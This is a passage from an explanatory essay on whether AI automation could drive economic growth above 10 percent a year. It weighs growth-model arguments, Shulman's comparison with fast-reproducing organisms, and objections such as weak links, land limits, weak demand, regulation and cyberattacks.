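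|---|---|---|---|
| One third | None | 0% | No |
| One third | All | 1.5% | No |
| Half | Half | 1% | No |
| Three quarters | Three quarters | 3% | Borderline |
| Nine tenths | Nine tenths | 9% | Yes |

In one example from Aghion and colleagues, automating half of production and half of research can be enough to make growth explode, but the example assumes that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimated. The condition also assumes that people can make up for a shortage in one task by doing more of another. If some tasks are weak links, machines have to do all of them before growth explodes.

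The second row, where all research but only a third of production is automated, helps explain the main conclusion of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They found that automating production raises growth under a wide range of assumptions, because machines can then build more machines even if technology doesn't improve. Automating research alone raises growth much less reliably. In their version of the semi-endogenous model, it raises long-run growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

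There could still be a large temporary surge. If software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Trammell and Korinek add that such a surge could bring forward the automation of everything else. They also argue that machines able to do all work would eventually come into use even if their price never fell, because wages would rise until human workers were more expensive.

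Even with automated production, though, consumption might grow more slowly than capital if machines took over building machines while people remained important in services. In one version of the model, consumption then grows only α times as fast as capital. With α at one third, 10 percent growth in the stock of machines would mean 3.3 percent growth in consumption.

The pessimism about automating research alone may not apply to computing. Ideas for better chips have become harder to find, but unusually slowly, and software efficiency has grown faster than the number of researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. In the model, growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.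 In the first, sectors improve each other's research, and in the second, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

Such a short time depends on extra research effort continuing to improve software as much as it has so far. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model predicts an explosion because algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. The case for that prediction is weaker if a million researchers working at once achieve much less than a thousand working a thousand times as long. Experiments often have to be run in sequence, and Trammell and Korinek show that if this limit is strict enough, adding researchers cannot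 push growth above a fixed rate.

### What machine workers would have to cost

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson made one of the earliest estimates of how fast an automated economy would grow. He assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output, that population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years. In his model, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year until machine workers are cheap enough to compete with people. Afterwards it grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, so that human labour keeps a fifth of its former weight in production, the economy doubles every 27 months.

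Nearly all of this increase comes from the assumption about computer prices. If they halved every ten years instead of every two, Hanson's equation would give about 12 percent a year. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3 percent, the same as before the machines arrived. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates forever. It is hard to rely heavily on a result that changes so much when one parameter changes slightly.

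Erdil and Besiroglu present three possible drivers of explosive growth. One is the loop between output and technology. Another works even with constant technology, because the stock of machine workers could simply grow very fast. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of a machine worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is again the investment share. They took a rough estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and priced that much computing at about $15,000. At that cost an investment share of 20 percent is enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and even investing all output would barely reach the threshold. Computing was halving in price about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference would take a little over eight years to make up.

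The $15,000 covers only computing. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000 but leave robots out of the calculation. If every machine worker needed one, growth of 30 percent would require investing about 83 percent of output. Investing 30 percent of output, a more ordinary share, would give growth of about 11 percent in their model, before depreciation. Many jobs need no robot, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, but physical machinery clearly matters more to the result than readers would gather from the headline figure.

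Their third driver is a one-time jump in output, which would happen if machines took over most tasks and could do them in almost unlimited quantity, leaving people to concentrate on the rest. With a middling assumption about how much the remaining tasks limit production, automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold, and automating nine tenths raises it a hundredfold. Spread over time, a fourfold rise could sustain 10 percent growth for about 15 years, and a hundredfold rise could sustain it for about 48. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, because "almost unlimited" is a generous assumption and automation could happen too slowly for growth to become exceptional.

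### The knife-edge objection

The best-known theoretical objection comes from Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation. The formula for a fully automated economy requires α to be exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in again and growth eventually fades, while if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond concludes that explosive growth is a trivial consequence of the chosen equation.

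The objection is correct about the very long run, but "eventually" can mean a long time. The table uses the same investment share, depreciation and starting output per dollar of capital as before, with no improvement in technology.

| α | Growth of output at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | Output when growth stops (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.7 |
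| 0.8 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 81 |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 20,000 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 1.2 billion |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | No limit |

Nothing dramatic happens between 0.95 and 1. Only growth at a constant rate forever needs the exact value.

It is also natural to consider an α of 0.95, since Trammell and Korinek note that land and other natural resources, which investment cannot multiply, receive less than 5 percent of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth would approach 20 percent a year with α at 0.95, compared with 1.5 percent with α at one third. The rise would be slow. Growth would take most of a century to go from about 10 percent to 15 percent, by which time output would be more than ten thousand times as large.

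If technology also responds to output, growth can keep accelerating at a lower α. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that any α above 0.68 is enough, using the estimate by Bloom and colleagues that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises technology by 0.32 percent. Hammond doubts that this response would stay at 0.32 as machine researchers multiplied, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He adds that increasing returns in one business need not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that keeps getting more productive eventually runs out of people who want pizza, and its discoveries are of little use for making hamburgers.

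These are good reasons to doubt endless acceleration, but weaker reasons to doubt the claim about 10 percent, because the table above is based on existing technology. Hammond himself expects a speed-up that "could be quite dramatic", though he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent.

A more serious problem for the 10 percent claim is that α might not be close to 1. The usual argument is that a second set of identical factories and workers would double output. But adding machine workers would not add customers, as adding human workers does, so the extra output would have to go to the same number of people, who may not want twice as much of everything. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this criticism, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output enormously without any new technology. That leaves a great deal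 of room for growth, but it does not show that demand would grow by 10 percent a year.

### Why "not forbidden" is a long way from "likely"

Many economists who doubt that growth will reach 10 percent accept that theory allows it. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to slow it. The disagreement is mostly about whether the conditions assumed in the models will hold.

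Hanson argued in 1998 that growth across the whole economy depends on the return from the worst project investors still find worth funding, because they fund the most profitable projects first. A technology that makes a few industries extremely profitable leaves that return almost unchanged. To raise it a great deal, a technology has to improve nearly every kind of capital, including the training of specialists, the distribution of goods and the granting of permits. Even electricity that cost nothing to generate would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay covers delivery. Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to raise the return enough quickly, although many technologies accumulating might do so in about a century and a half.

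Machines that could do any job would come closer to meeting it than anything Hanson considered in that paper, since labour goes into almost every project. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence, because the forecast applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Economists' estimates of α, of the difficulty of finding ideas and of the willingness to save come from economies where people did most of the work. No one has ever measured the most important number in the growth formula, output per dollar of capital in an economy run by machines.

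## Biological reproduction as evidence that fast growth is physically possible

No automated economy exists to measure, but living things already do much of what one would have to do. They collect energy and raw materials and build copies of all their own parts. Some do this in days or hours. The independent researcher Carl Shulman argues from their speed that physics would allow an automated economy to grow far faster than 10 percent a year.

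### Shulman's argument

Shulman made the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 and again in 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin. An organism is a physical system that can reproduce itself. A duckweed plant, for example, turns sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals into a second duckweed plant that can do the same. By Shulman's figures, duckweed doubles in a couple of days and cyanobacteria, which are microbes that live on sunlight, in as little as twelve hours. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. The laws of physics therefore permit productive systems with very short doubling times. If machines did all the work, the economy could also copy itself, and its growth would depend on how quickly it did so until it ran short of natural resources.

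Flies have legs, wings and brains, so their population growth shows that bodies that move and do some computing can multiply quickly, as algae can.

Shulman forecasts that an automated economy would double in months. He bases this mainly on what chips, robots and solar panels cost to make, so the forecast does not depend on the biology. The organisms show that a doubling time of months is nowhere near a physical limit.

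### How fast organisms reproduce

Shulman's figure of twelve hours per doubling is cautious for cyanobacteria. The strain described in *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* doubled in 1.9 hours at 41°C, under constant bright light and with about seventy times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary air contains. A strain from a lake in Mumbai, described in *Genome Features and Biochemical Characteristics*, doubled in about 2.4 hours even without extra carbon dioxide. *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp*, a study of a strain from the Peruvian Amazon, lists doubling times from 1.5 to 11.8 hours, although these are hard to compare because laboratories use very different light and temperatures.

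In the 2024 interview, Wiblin roughly estimated that a mouse population could double in a couple of months and a human population could grow by about 4 percent a year. Simple arithmetic supports both estimates. Suppose a mouse has its first litter at nine weeks and another every four weeks, with six pups in each. If all the pups survive, the population doubles in under four weeks, so Wiblin's estimate is cautious too. If each human couple has six surviving children and generations are 28 years apart, the population triples every 28 years, which is growth of 4 percent a year.

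The table converts these doubling times into yearly growth. The last column shows how long one tonne of each organism would take to reach the mass of the Earth with unlimited resources.

| Organism | Doubling time | Multiple after one year | From one tonne to the mass of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cyanobacterium | 1.9 hours | 10^1388 | 6 days |
| Cyanobacterium, Shulman's figure | 12 hours | 10^220 | 5 weeks |
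| Duckweed | 2 days | 10^55 | 5 months |
| Fruit fly (a hundredfold in four weeks) | 4.2 days | 10^26 | 10 months |
| Mouse | 2 months | 64 | 12 years |
| Human | 18 years | 1.04 | 1,280 years |

None of this happens, because any habitat fills up. A larger habitat delays that only slightly, since ten doublings multiply a population about a thousandfold. If duckweed kept doubling every two days, it would need only twenty more days to cover a lake a thousand times the size of its pond.

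An economy growing by 10 percent a year doubles every 7.3 years. Mice double more than forty times as fast, even on Wiblin's guess, and duckweed about 1,300 times as fast. In terms of the growth formula for a fully automated economy, duckweed produces new tissue at a rate of about 126 times its own mass a year, while the American economy produces 41 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. A machine economy could copy itself hundreds of times more slowly than duckweed and still grow by more than 10 percent a year. People are the only organism in the table that could not multiply that fast, and every economy so far has depended on them for labour.

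### What an existence proof establishes

This kind of argument is an existence proof, in which one real example is enough to show that something is possible. Duckweed gathers its own energy, copies all its parts and doubles within a year, so no law of nature rules out a system that can do this.

But duckweed shows only that fast copying is possible for something with soft tissue, a wet habitat and a single product. It does not show that a system that includes steel, microchips and motorways could copy itself as fast. Nor does it show whether anyone can build such a system, how long that would take or what it would cost. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it with an engine in 1903. The aircraft people built were worse than birds in some ways, such as being unable to reproduce, and much better in others. Similarly, machines might copy themselves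 more slowly or more quickly than the fastest organism.

The physicist Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has used data on existing industry to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. Vasco Grilo wrote, in a note accompanying a repost of an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), that these analyses show that such growth is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That applies even more strongly to an argument based on how fast pond plants reproduce, since a reader could accept every step of it and still think growth above 10 percent very improbable.

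### Larger organisms reproduce more slowly

Wiblin raised the most obvious objection with Shulman. Reproduction slows down from microbes to flies to mice to people, and an industrial economy is bigger and more complicated than any of them, so its natural doubling time may be measured in years.

The pattern is real. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and 9 machines, some of them built and others only proposed. Across nearly twenty orders of magnitude, the points follow a trend:

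replication time = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

The time is in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. Something 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to reproduce, so its growth rate is roughly a tenth as high. The growth rate also depends on the number of offspring per generation, which is hundreds for a fly and two for a bacterium. The three machines in the table below are proposals that nobody has built.

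| Replicator | Mass | Time on the trend line | Actual or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10^−15 kg | 53 minutes | 20–60 minutes for fast species |
| Mouse | 20 g | 11 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Human | 60 kg | 1.6 years | Around 20 years or more |
| Lackner–Wendt "auxon" | 20 kg | 14 months | 5 months |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

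If the trend held exactly, a self-copying unit heavier than about 28 tonnes would take more than 7.3 years to replicate, which is too slow for growth above 10 percent a year. It is hard to imagine a complete set of mines, smelters and chip factories that weighs so little. But the trend is very rough. The replication times of the three machines differ from it by factors of three to ten, and a tenfold error in time changes the 28-tonne threshold by a factor of 10,000.

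A bigger problem is that the line describes a single body that has to grow up before it reproduces, whereas an economy is more like a forest, which expands by adding trees. China's buildings, roads and machines weigh many billions of tonnes. On the trend line, a single replicator of one billion tonnes would take about 560 years to reproduce, but Chinese output doubled roughly every seven years for three decades. China was copying technology from elsewhere, but it still had to build the roads and factories. An economy's total size is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can double, and the size of its individual machines may matter more.

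Shulman accepted that the trend exists and gave two reasons why it might not carry over to machines. One is that a large wild animal spends most of its energy finding food, so it cannot grow at full speed. Breeders have produced chickens that, with unlimited feed, take six weeks to grow far larger than a wild adult. Cell biology also suggests that something other than basic cellular machinery limits how fast large animals grow. According to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, the fastest-dividing human cells need about eight hours to copy their DNA and roughly fifteen more for the other stages. Human cells can therefore double in about a day, while human populations need at least eighteen years.

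The other reason is that a child needs many years of practice to become a capable adult, and each new child starts from the beginning. An AI system can train on thousands of chips at once, and afterwards anyone can copy the finished software onto a new chip. This is the stronger reply, because copying removes a delay that accounts for much of the human generation time. The long learning period also explains why people are so far above the trend line.

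It applies only to the software, however. Factories still have to make the chips, and in the 2023 interview Shulman pointed out that brains are a poor model for this. A brain grows by cell division and forms partly random connections, so no two are alike and nobody can load a file into one. A chip can run copied software because its makers control its structure extremely precisely, and a tiny flaw can ruin it. The fast growth of a fly's brain is therefore weak evidence that factories could make useful computers at the same speed.

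If smaller things copy themselves faster, engineers could also speed up growth by shrinking the machines. A reader commenting on Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimated that most industrial processes run N times as fast when the equipment is N times smaller, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. By the reader's estimate, a self-copying machine shop shrunk fivefold would double in about five weeks, and it could later build full-sized equipment. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour might double in days or weeks once machines work at the scale of molecules. That technology does not exist, and Freitas and Merkle's design for a molecular assembler would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than organisms of its size.

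### Organisms find their inputs ready-made

Another objection is that fast-growing organisms get food that is already processed. Chickens grow quickly because farmers grind and deliver their feed, flies eat fruit that a tree has already made, and the bacteria that divide every 20 minutes live in a rich broth of sugars and amino acids. An economy has to make its inputs from raw materials. To make one tonne of copper, for example, miners have to dig up and process about 200 tonnes of rock, and copper is only one of thousands of materials that go into an economy's machines.

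Freitas and Merkle also found that replication time depends on more than a machine's mass. Replication takes longer when the machine has more parts and when it has to make them from disordered raw material. One of the fastest machines for its size in their data was a simple LEGO robot that only had to assemble finished pieces.

Cyanobacteria are a partial answer, since they build themselves from carbon dioxide, water, light and a few salts. Making their own food slows their growth, but the fastest still double in one and a half to two hours, compared with 20 minutes for bacteria that live on broth. However, their minerals come already dissolved, and in the laboratory people supply the lamps, warmth and extra carbon dioxide. Shulman conceded that ideal conditions have to be set up, and that the equipment may reproduce more slowly than the organism it supports. In his view, the world does not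 live on cyanobacteria because those conditions are hard to provide and the product is hard to get out of the water.

Biology cannot settle how much starting from rock slows an economy's growth, and industrial data are better evidence. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses tables that cover 402 American industries, including mining and refining, and they still imply that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. If that is right, long supply chains make machines reproduce hundreds of times more slowly than duckweed, but still fast enough for growth far above 10 percent a year.

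### Populations level off

The growth rates in the first table never last. The Amazonian cyanobacterium doubled every eight hours at its fastest, but its culture stopped growing within twelve days. If it had kept up its fastest rate for all twelve days, it would have grown by a factor of about 50 billion. Over centuries, most wild populations barely grow.

Biologists often describe this with the logistic equation:

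growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate without crowding, N is the population and K is the largest population the habitat can support. A population at a tenth of that limit grows at 90 percent of its maximum rate, and one at nine tenths grows at only 10 percent of that rate.

If an economy followed this equation, the effect of crowding would depend heavily on how fast the economy could grow when uncrowded. One that could double every year would keep growing by more than 10 percent a year until it had used about 86 percent of the available room. One with a maximum rate of 12 percent would drop below 10 percent after using only 16 percent of the room. A real economy would probably slow down earlier than the equation implies, because people use the best ores and sites first.

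Shulman agrees that growth would level off. He expects an automated economy to expand until it reaches limits on land, sunlight or waste heat, and thinks those limits are far away. The objection is a good one against extrapolating biological rates for a century, but it is much weaker against a burst of fast growth, since a century of growth at 10 percent a year is fewer than fourteen doublings, which a fast cyanobacterium can complete in little more than a day.

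### More copies are not the same as more output

Multiplying one organism is not economic growth in the usual sense, because an economy has to produce many different things that people want. Duckweed, for example, loses value as it becomes abundant. The first few tonnes from a pond might sell as animal feed, but after a million tonnes the owner would pay to have it removed.

A growing cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules and has to double all of them in the right proportions, as an economy has to expand its power stations along with its steelworks. Once an economy has twice as many general-purpose machines, it can also use them to make houses or medicines, but whatever it makes for people is not available for making more machines. Binder accepts this trade-off. His forecast is for physical output rather than GDP, and the economy that grows fastest in his calculations mostly makes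 machinery, materials, energy and factories. Biological growth doesn't show how much people would pay for the extra goods, so it supports a claim about physical capacity better than one about gross world product. But a system capable of doubling every year could devote much of its output to consumption and still grow by 10 percent.

Industrial users of cyanobacteria already face a version of this problem. *Synechocystis*, the most widely used kind, doubles in five to six hours, which would be extremely fast for a factory. Yet *Toward Sustainability*, a 2026 review of the use of cyanobacteria to make chemicals, counts "inherently slow growth and modest biomass accumulation" among the main obstacles. Manufacturers care about how much product a tank yields each day, and a culture that doubles quickly while it is thin may never yield very much.

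In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Binder compared industrial systems with organisms. The fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae double every couple of hours in good conditions, which shows that self-replication can be much faster than in any industrial system he had modelled. But algae cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances, so Binder concluded that nothing like them could power a real economy.

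Advanced nanotechnology might avoid some of these weaknesses, but the physical limits behind them would remain. A power system that stores energy overnight and carries it across a country needs a great deal of material for batteries and cables, however small the machines that build it. Binder estimates that such a system would still take weeks to double. Machines could do without most of that material if they used all their energy where they collected it, much as each algal cell runs on the light that falls on it. Binder could not rule out that the energy production of such machines could double in several days, limited mainly by how thin a solar panel can be.

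## The case that growth will stay below 10 percent in practice

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline, which would be more than twice the usual American rate. They hold this view even though they think AI will keep improving very quickly and write that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. Moll has also taken the low-growth side of a *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They take no position on what the economy might look like in 2080.

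### Thinking in levels

Moll and Imas advise people to start with a level of income instead of a growth rate. People can estimate how much richer the average person will be in 15 years, then calculate the growth rate that this implies.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (start = 1) | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
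| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |

Someone who expects incomes to double in 15 years, and considers that remarkable, is forecasting growth of 4.7 percent a year. The required rate is higher if growth takes time to pick up. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, incomes would have to grow by 6.1 percent a year over the next ten to double, and by 14.2 percent a year to reach 4.2 times their starting level.

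Working out the incomes that a growth forecast implies is a good way to understand the forecast, but if those incomes seem implausible, that is only weak evidence that the forecast is wrong. People judge which incomes are plausible from the growth they have lived through. Someone in China in 1979 who judged this way would probably have ruled out the twentyfold rise in output over the next three decades.

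Most of the argument concerns five assumptions that Moll and Imas think must all hold for growth to reach double digits. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. AI has to speed up technological progress by automating research.

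A list like this can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 17 percent. But they are not independent, because an AI system that could do any job would make several of them likely at once.

### Fast automation across the whole economy

New technologies have usually spread slowly. Power stations began operating in the 1880s, but according to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026), American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s. Driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do nearly all the driving.

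In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published an early and very low estimate of how much AI would add to productivity. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For instance, if AI affected 5 percent of all work and cut its cost by 13 percent, productivity would rise by 0.65 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that Acemoglu's own upper estimate was 0.66 percent in total over ten years. It fell below 0.53 percent once he allowed for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

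The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the accuracy of the result depends on the two numbers being multiplied. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Both estimates were made when AI could do far less than it can now, and the share of work it can affect is the number most likely to have changed.

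Companies' spending suggests that they expect much more growth. Five large firms spent $155 billion on capital in 2022 and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated how much growth would justify such spending. They found between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra growth in total by 2030, and expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year. These estimates reflect what investors believe, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before. The range is also too wide to support a firm conclusion.

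Regulation could slow automation further. Local bans on building have pushed house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction, even though allowing more homes would bring very large gains. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman accepts that such rules are costly but notes that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly. He expects governments to allow more building when it pays much better.

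Erdil and Besiroglu add that restrictions would hold back growth worldwide only if all the major countries kept cooperating, even as the cost of training AI systems fell and the gains from abandoning the restrictions rose. A simple calculation supports their argument. If one permissive country produced a tenth of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, world growth would pass 10 percent in about five years.

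That reply is stronger for the world as a whole than for any one rich country, and Moll and Imas are writing about advanced economies. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves name the regulatory response as one of the main reasons not to be confident in explosive growth.

### Weak links

Even very fast automation might do little for total output if the remaining work is hard to do without. This is called the "weak links" argument, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Kremer, who also devised the population model, built a theory of production around the same idea. He named it after the rubber O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger, because the failure of a cheap seal destroyed the expensive shuttle in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

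Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance, then

output = [sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which use of a task falls, relative to other tasks, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, but if σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of most tasks.

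With two equally important tasks and σ at one half, the formula reduces to

output = 2 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If half the economy's tasks became free, output would double and then stop rising. A commute with an hour on the train and an hour on foot has the same kind of limit. A train ten times as fast would cut the journey from two hours to 66 minutes. A train that took no time would still leave the hour on foot, so the commuter could make at most twice as many trips.

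More generally, suppose tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at one half, unlimited free software would make Americans only 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, this would raise output by less than a fifth.

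These small numbers depend on the words "nothing else changes". In the calculation, the programmers and accountants whom machines replace do no other work. If everyone and everything that automation frees moved to the remaining tasks and was equally productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gains would be much larger:

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if freed workers stay idle, σ = 0.3 | Same, σ = 0.5 | Output if they move to other tasks, σ = 0.3 | Same, σ = 0.5 |
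|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 7 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti find that making half the economy free only doubles output, while Erdil and Besiroglu find a fourfold rise. Their equations are almost the same, but the results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move to other jobs. The truth is probably in between, since some accountants could retrain as electricians or nurses but few could do so quickly.

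Past experience with computers fits the idea of weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. People have not become 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

Shulman does not dispute this history but draws a different lesson. Early computers could do only arithmetic, and more arithmetic was of little use without more of other kinds of work. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. Doubling a country's population, by contrast, can double its output, because people can do every kind of task. Shulman expects computers to become more like people in this respect as they learn to do more of the work. This is a good reason not to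 extrapolate from spreadsheets, but it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do nearly every task.

### How spending shifts towards what stays expensive

Weak links also change what people spend money on. When σ is below 1 and something becomes 10 percent cheaper, people buy more of it, but less than 10 percent more, so they spend less on it. Farms produce far more food than they did a century ago, yet food takes a much smaller share of household budgets. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

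It matters because the growth of total output is an average of growth in its parts, weighted by what people spend on each. Suppose the supply of half of everything people buy starts growing by 30 percent a year, while the other half grows by 1 percent, with σ at one half:

| Year | Share of spending on the fast-growing half | Growth of total output | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% | 1.0 |
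| 5 | 22% | 7.4% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7% | 3.2% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4 |

Under these assumptions, half the economy can keep overall growth above 10 percent for only a little more than three years, even though machines keep improving as fast as before.

Moll and Imas list the things that might stay expensive: messy jobs, goods that people value because of a relationship with another person, and scarce physical inputs. Radiology is an example of a messy job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. As Jones pointed out in a May 2026 talk, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones also argues that people work less as they get richer, which would make human labour scarcer just when it limits output most.

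Childcare is often cited as work that people will always want other people to do, but Shulman doubts this. A robot nanny could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of children and never lose its temper. A human nanny would have to work about as many hours as the parents saved, and he thinks few parents would pay for that much labor to get a worse service. He may be right, but people already pay extra for handmade goods and live concerts when cheaper substitutes are excellent. The effect on growth depends on how large a share of spending will go to work that people prefer humans to do, which nobody can estimate from today's prices.

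Land is a harder limit, because machines cannot make more of it in places like central London. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely say how much growth they would still allow. The weak-link formula gives a rough answer. If land and natural resources earn 5 percent of income and their supply never grows, unlimited amounts of everything else would multiply output by 3.6 with σ at 0.3, or by 20 with σ at 0.5. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would reach those limits in about 13 and 31 years, though growth would slow well before then. Land could therefore end a boom within a few decades, but it would not prevent one from starting. Taller buildings and better farming would probably make land easier to replace than a σ of 0.3 implies.

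### Buyers for the extra output

Someone has to want the extra goods and be able to pay for them. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that most studies of AI and growth are about how much more the economy could produce, and few cover what people would do with the extra output.

At 10 percent growth a year, the average American would have about four times today's income after 15 years. Households with that income already exist, and they still seem to find things to buy. But they spend much of their money on housing in desirable locations and on other people's time, which are the hardest things for machines to supply. Rising incomes would therefore create plenty of demand, but not necessarily for what AI makes cheap.

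Consumers' ability to pay could also limit growth. Workers now receive roughly two thirds of national income and spend most of it. If machines replaced them, that income would go to the owners of the machines, who tend to save more. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, describes how this could hold back innovation. Large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. The consumer market would then shrink relative to the economy, which would reduce the reward for developing better AI.

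Weak consumer demand is a better objection to the most extreme forecasts than to growth just above 10 percent. In the simple model of a fully automated economy, growth of 10 percent a year required investing 30 percent of output, which left 70 percent for consumption. Growth of 45 percent required investing all of it. Governments could also tax the owners and give money to everyone else. Jones remarks that rich countries already redistribute a great deal, and that an economy transformed by AI would have enormously more to share. Growth models cannot predict whether governments would do this in time, because that depends on politics.

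Part of the problem does not apply to Binder's forecast of physical output, because factories that build more factories can expand for a while without consumers if a government or a very patient investor is willing to pay.

### Cyberattacks

Weak links make damage more harmful and improvements less valuable. Suppose a payment system accounts for 2 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3. Making the system infinitely productive would raise output by only about 1 percent, but cutting its capacity by 90 percent would halve output, because almost every other business depends on it. Jones warns that the harm from AI may therefore arrive sooner than the benefits, for instance if someone uses a system that is superhuman at software engineering to break into banks or a virology laboratory.

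But this is the least convincing of the five arguments that growth will stay below 10 percent. A single attack lowers output temporarily, and output then grows unusually fast as companies repair the damage. To keep growth permanently below 10 percent in an economy that would otherwise grow by 12 percent a year, attackers would have to destroy nearly 2 percent of output every year, on top of the losses from earlier years. Fear of attacks might slow growth more than the attacks themselves if it led banks and hospitals to keep AI out of their most important systems.

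### Research that automates itself

The forecasts of fastest growth assume that AI will do research and that its discoveries will allow further automation. Jones and Tonetti included this feedback loop in their model to see how much weak links would slow it.

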